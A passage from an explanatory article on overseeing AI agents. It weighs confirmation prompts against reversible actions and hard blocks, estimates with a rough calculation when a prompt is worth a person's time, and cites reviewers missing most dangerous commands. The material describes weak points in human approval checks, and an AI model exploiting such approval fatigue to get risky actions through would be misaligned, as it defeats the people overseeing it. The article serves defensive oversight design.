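Firms can also make an action easier to reverse instead of asking a person to confirm it. If the payment tool waits a day before sending money and notifies the head of accounts, she has that day to cancel a suspicious payment and doesn't have to approve all the others. This only works if she reads the notifications.

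For some actions, the owner shouldn't be able to click "approve". The invoice assistant, for example, should have no way to ask for permission to email out the payroll. Anthropic puts sending code or secrets to outsiders in a category that auto mode should never allow, so a user who wants to do it has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. In 2025, OpenAI similarly had its early browser agent, Operator, refuse high-risk tasks and ask before critical actions, and monitored it for other threats.

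### Many prompts or few?

The best argument for frequent confirmation prompts is that nobody can list every dangerous action in advance. The head of accounts may notice that a supplier has billed for work it never did, which no rule about amounts or accounts would catch. Asking for confirmation of every action also avoids relying on a classifier that sometimes misreads what the user wanted. For somebody who reads every request, frequent prompts could be the safer choice.

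Few people seem to read that carefully, though, and every unnecessary prompt makes the next one easier to ignore. A rough calculation shows how much the choice of prompts matters. The expected saving from a prompt is

chance of fraud × loss × chance that the person catches it.

Suppose that one routine payment in 10,000 is fraudulent, that a fraud costs $5,000, and that the head of accounts catches 13.6% of frauds, as the testers did. Each prompt saves about 7 cents on average, which is less than the cost of a minute of her time. Now suppose that one payment in 100 to a new account is fraudulent, and that she catches 80% of these frauds because she phones the supplier. Each prompt now saves $40 on average. All these numbers except the 13.6% are invented, but the gap is so large that even big changes to them would not alter the conclusion.

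Showing people fewer prompts isn't enough, since Anthropic's testers missed most of the dangerous commands even early in a session. The remaining prompts also have to show what is unusual and give people a way to check it. People seem to engage more with some kinds of request than others. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it proposes and 3% of its permission requests. However, they may reject a plan because they prefer another approach, so the higher rate doesn't show that people are better at spotting danger in plans.

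Fewer prompts also mean that more actions go ahead without anyone looking at them, so a firm should tighten the agent's permissions first. OpenAI's similar advice for Codex is that if too many ordinary actions need review, the user should adjust the sandbox to allow that specific work, rather than have the reviewer keep approving the same requests.

This approach suits the invoice assistant well because its job is narrow. A list of approved accounts and a weekly limit can cover nearly all its payments, so the head of accounts may have to confirm only a few a month. A coding agent's work is too varied for its owner to list in advance, so an automated check is more useful there, with a person reviewing changes to live systems.
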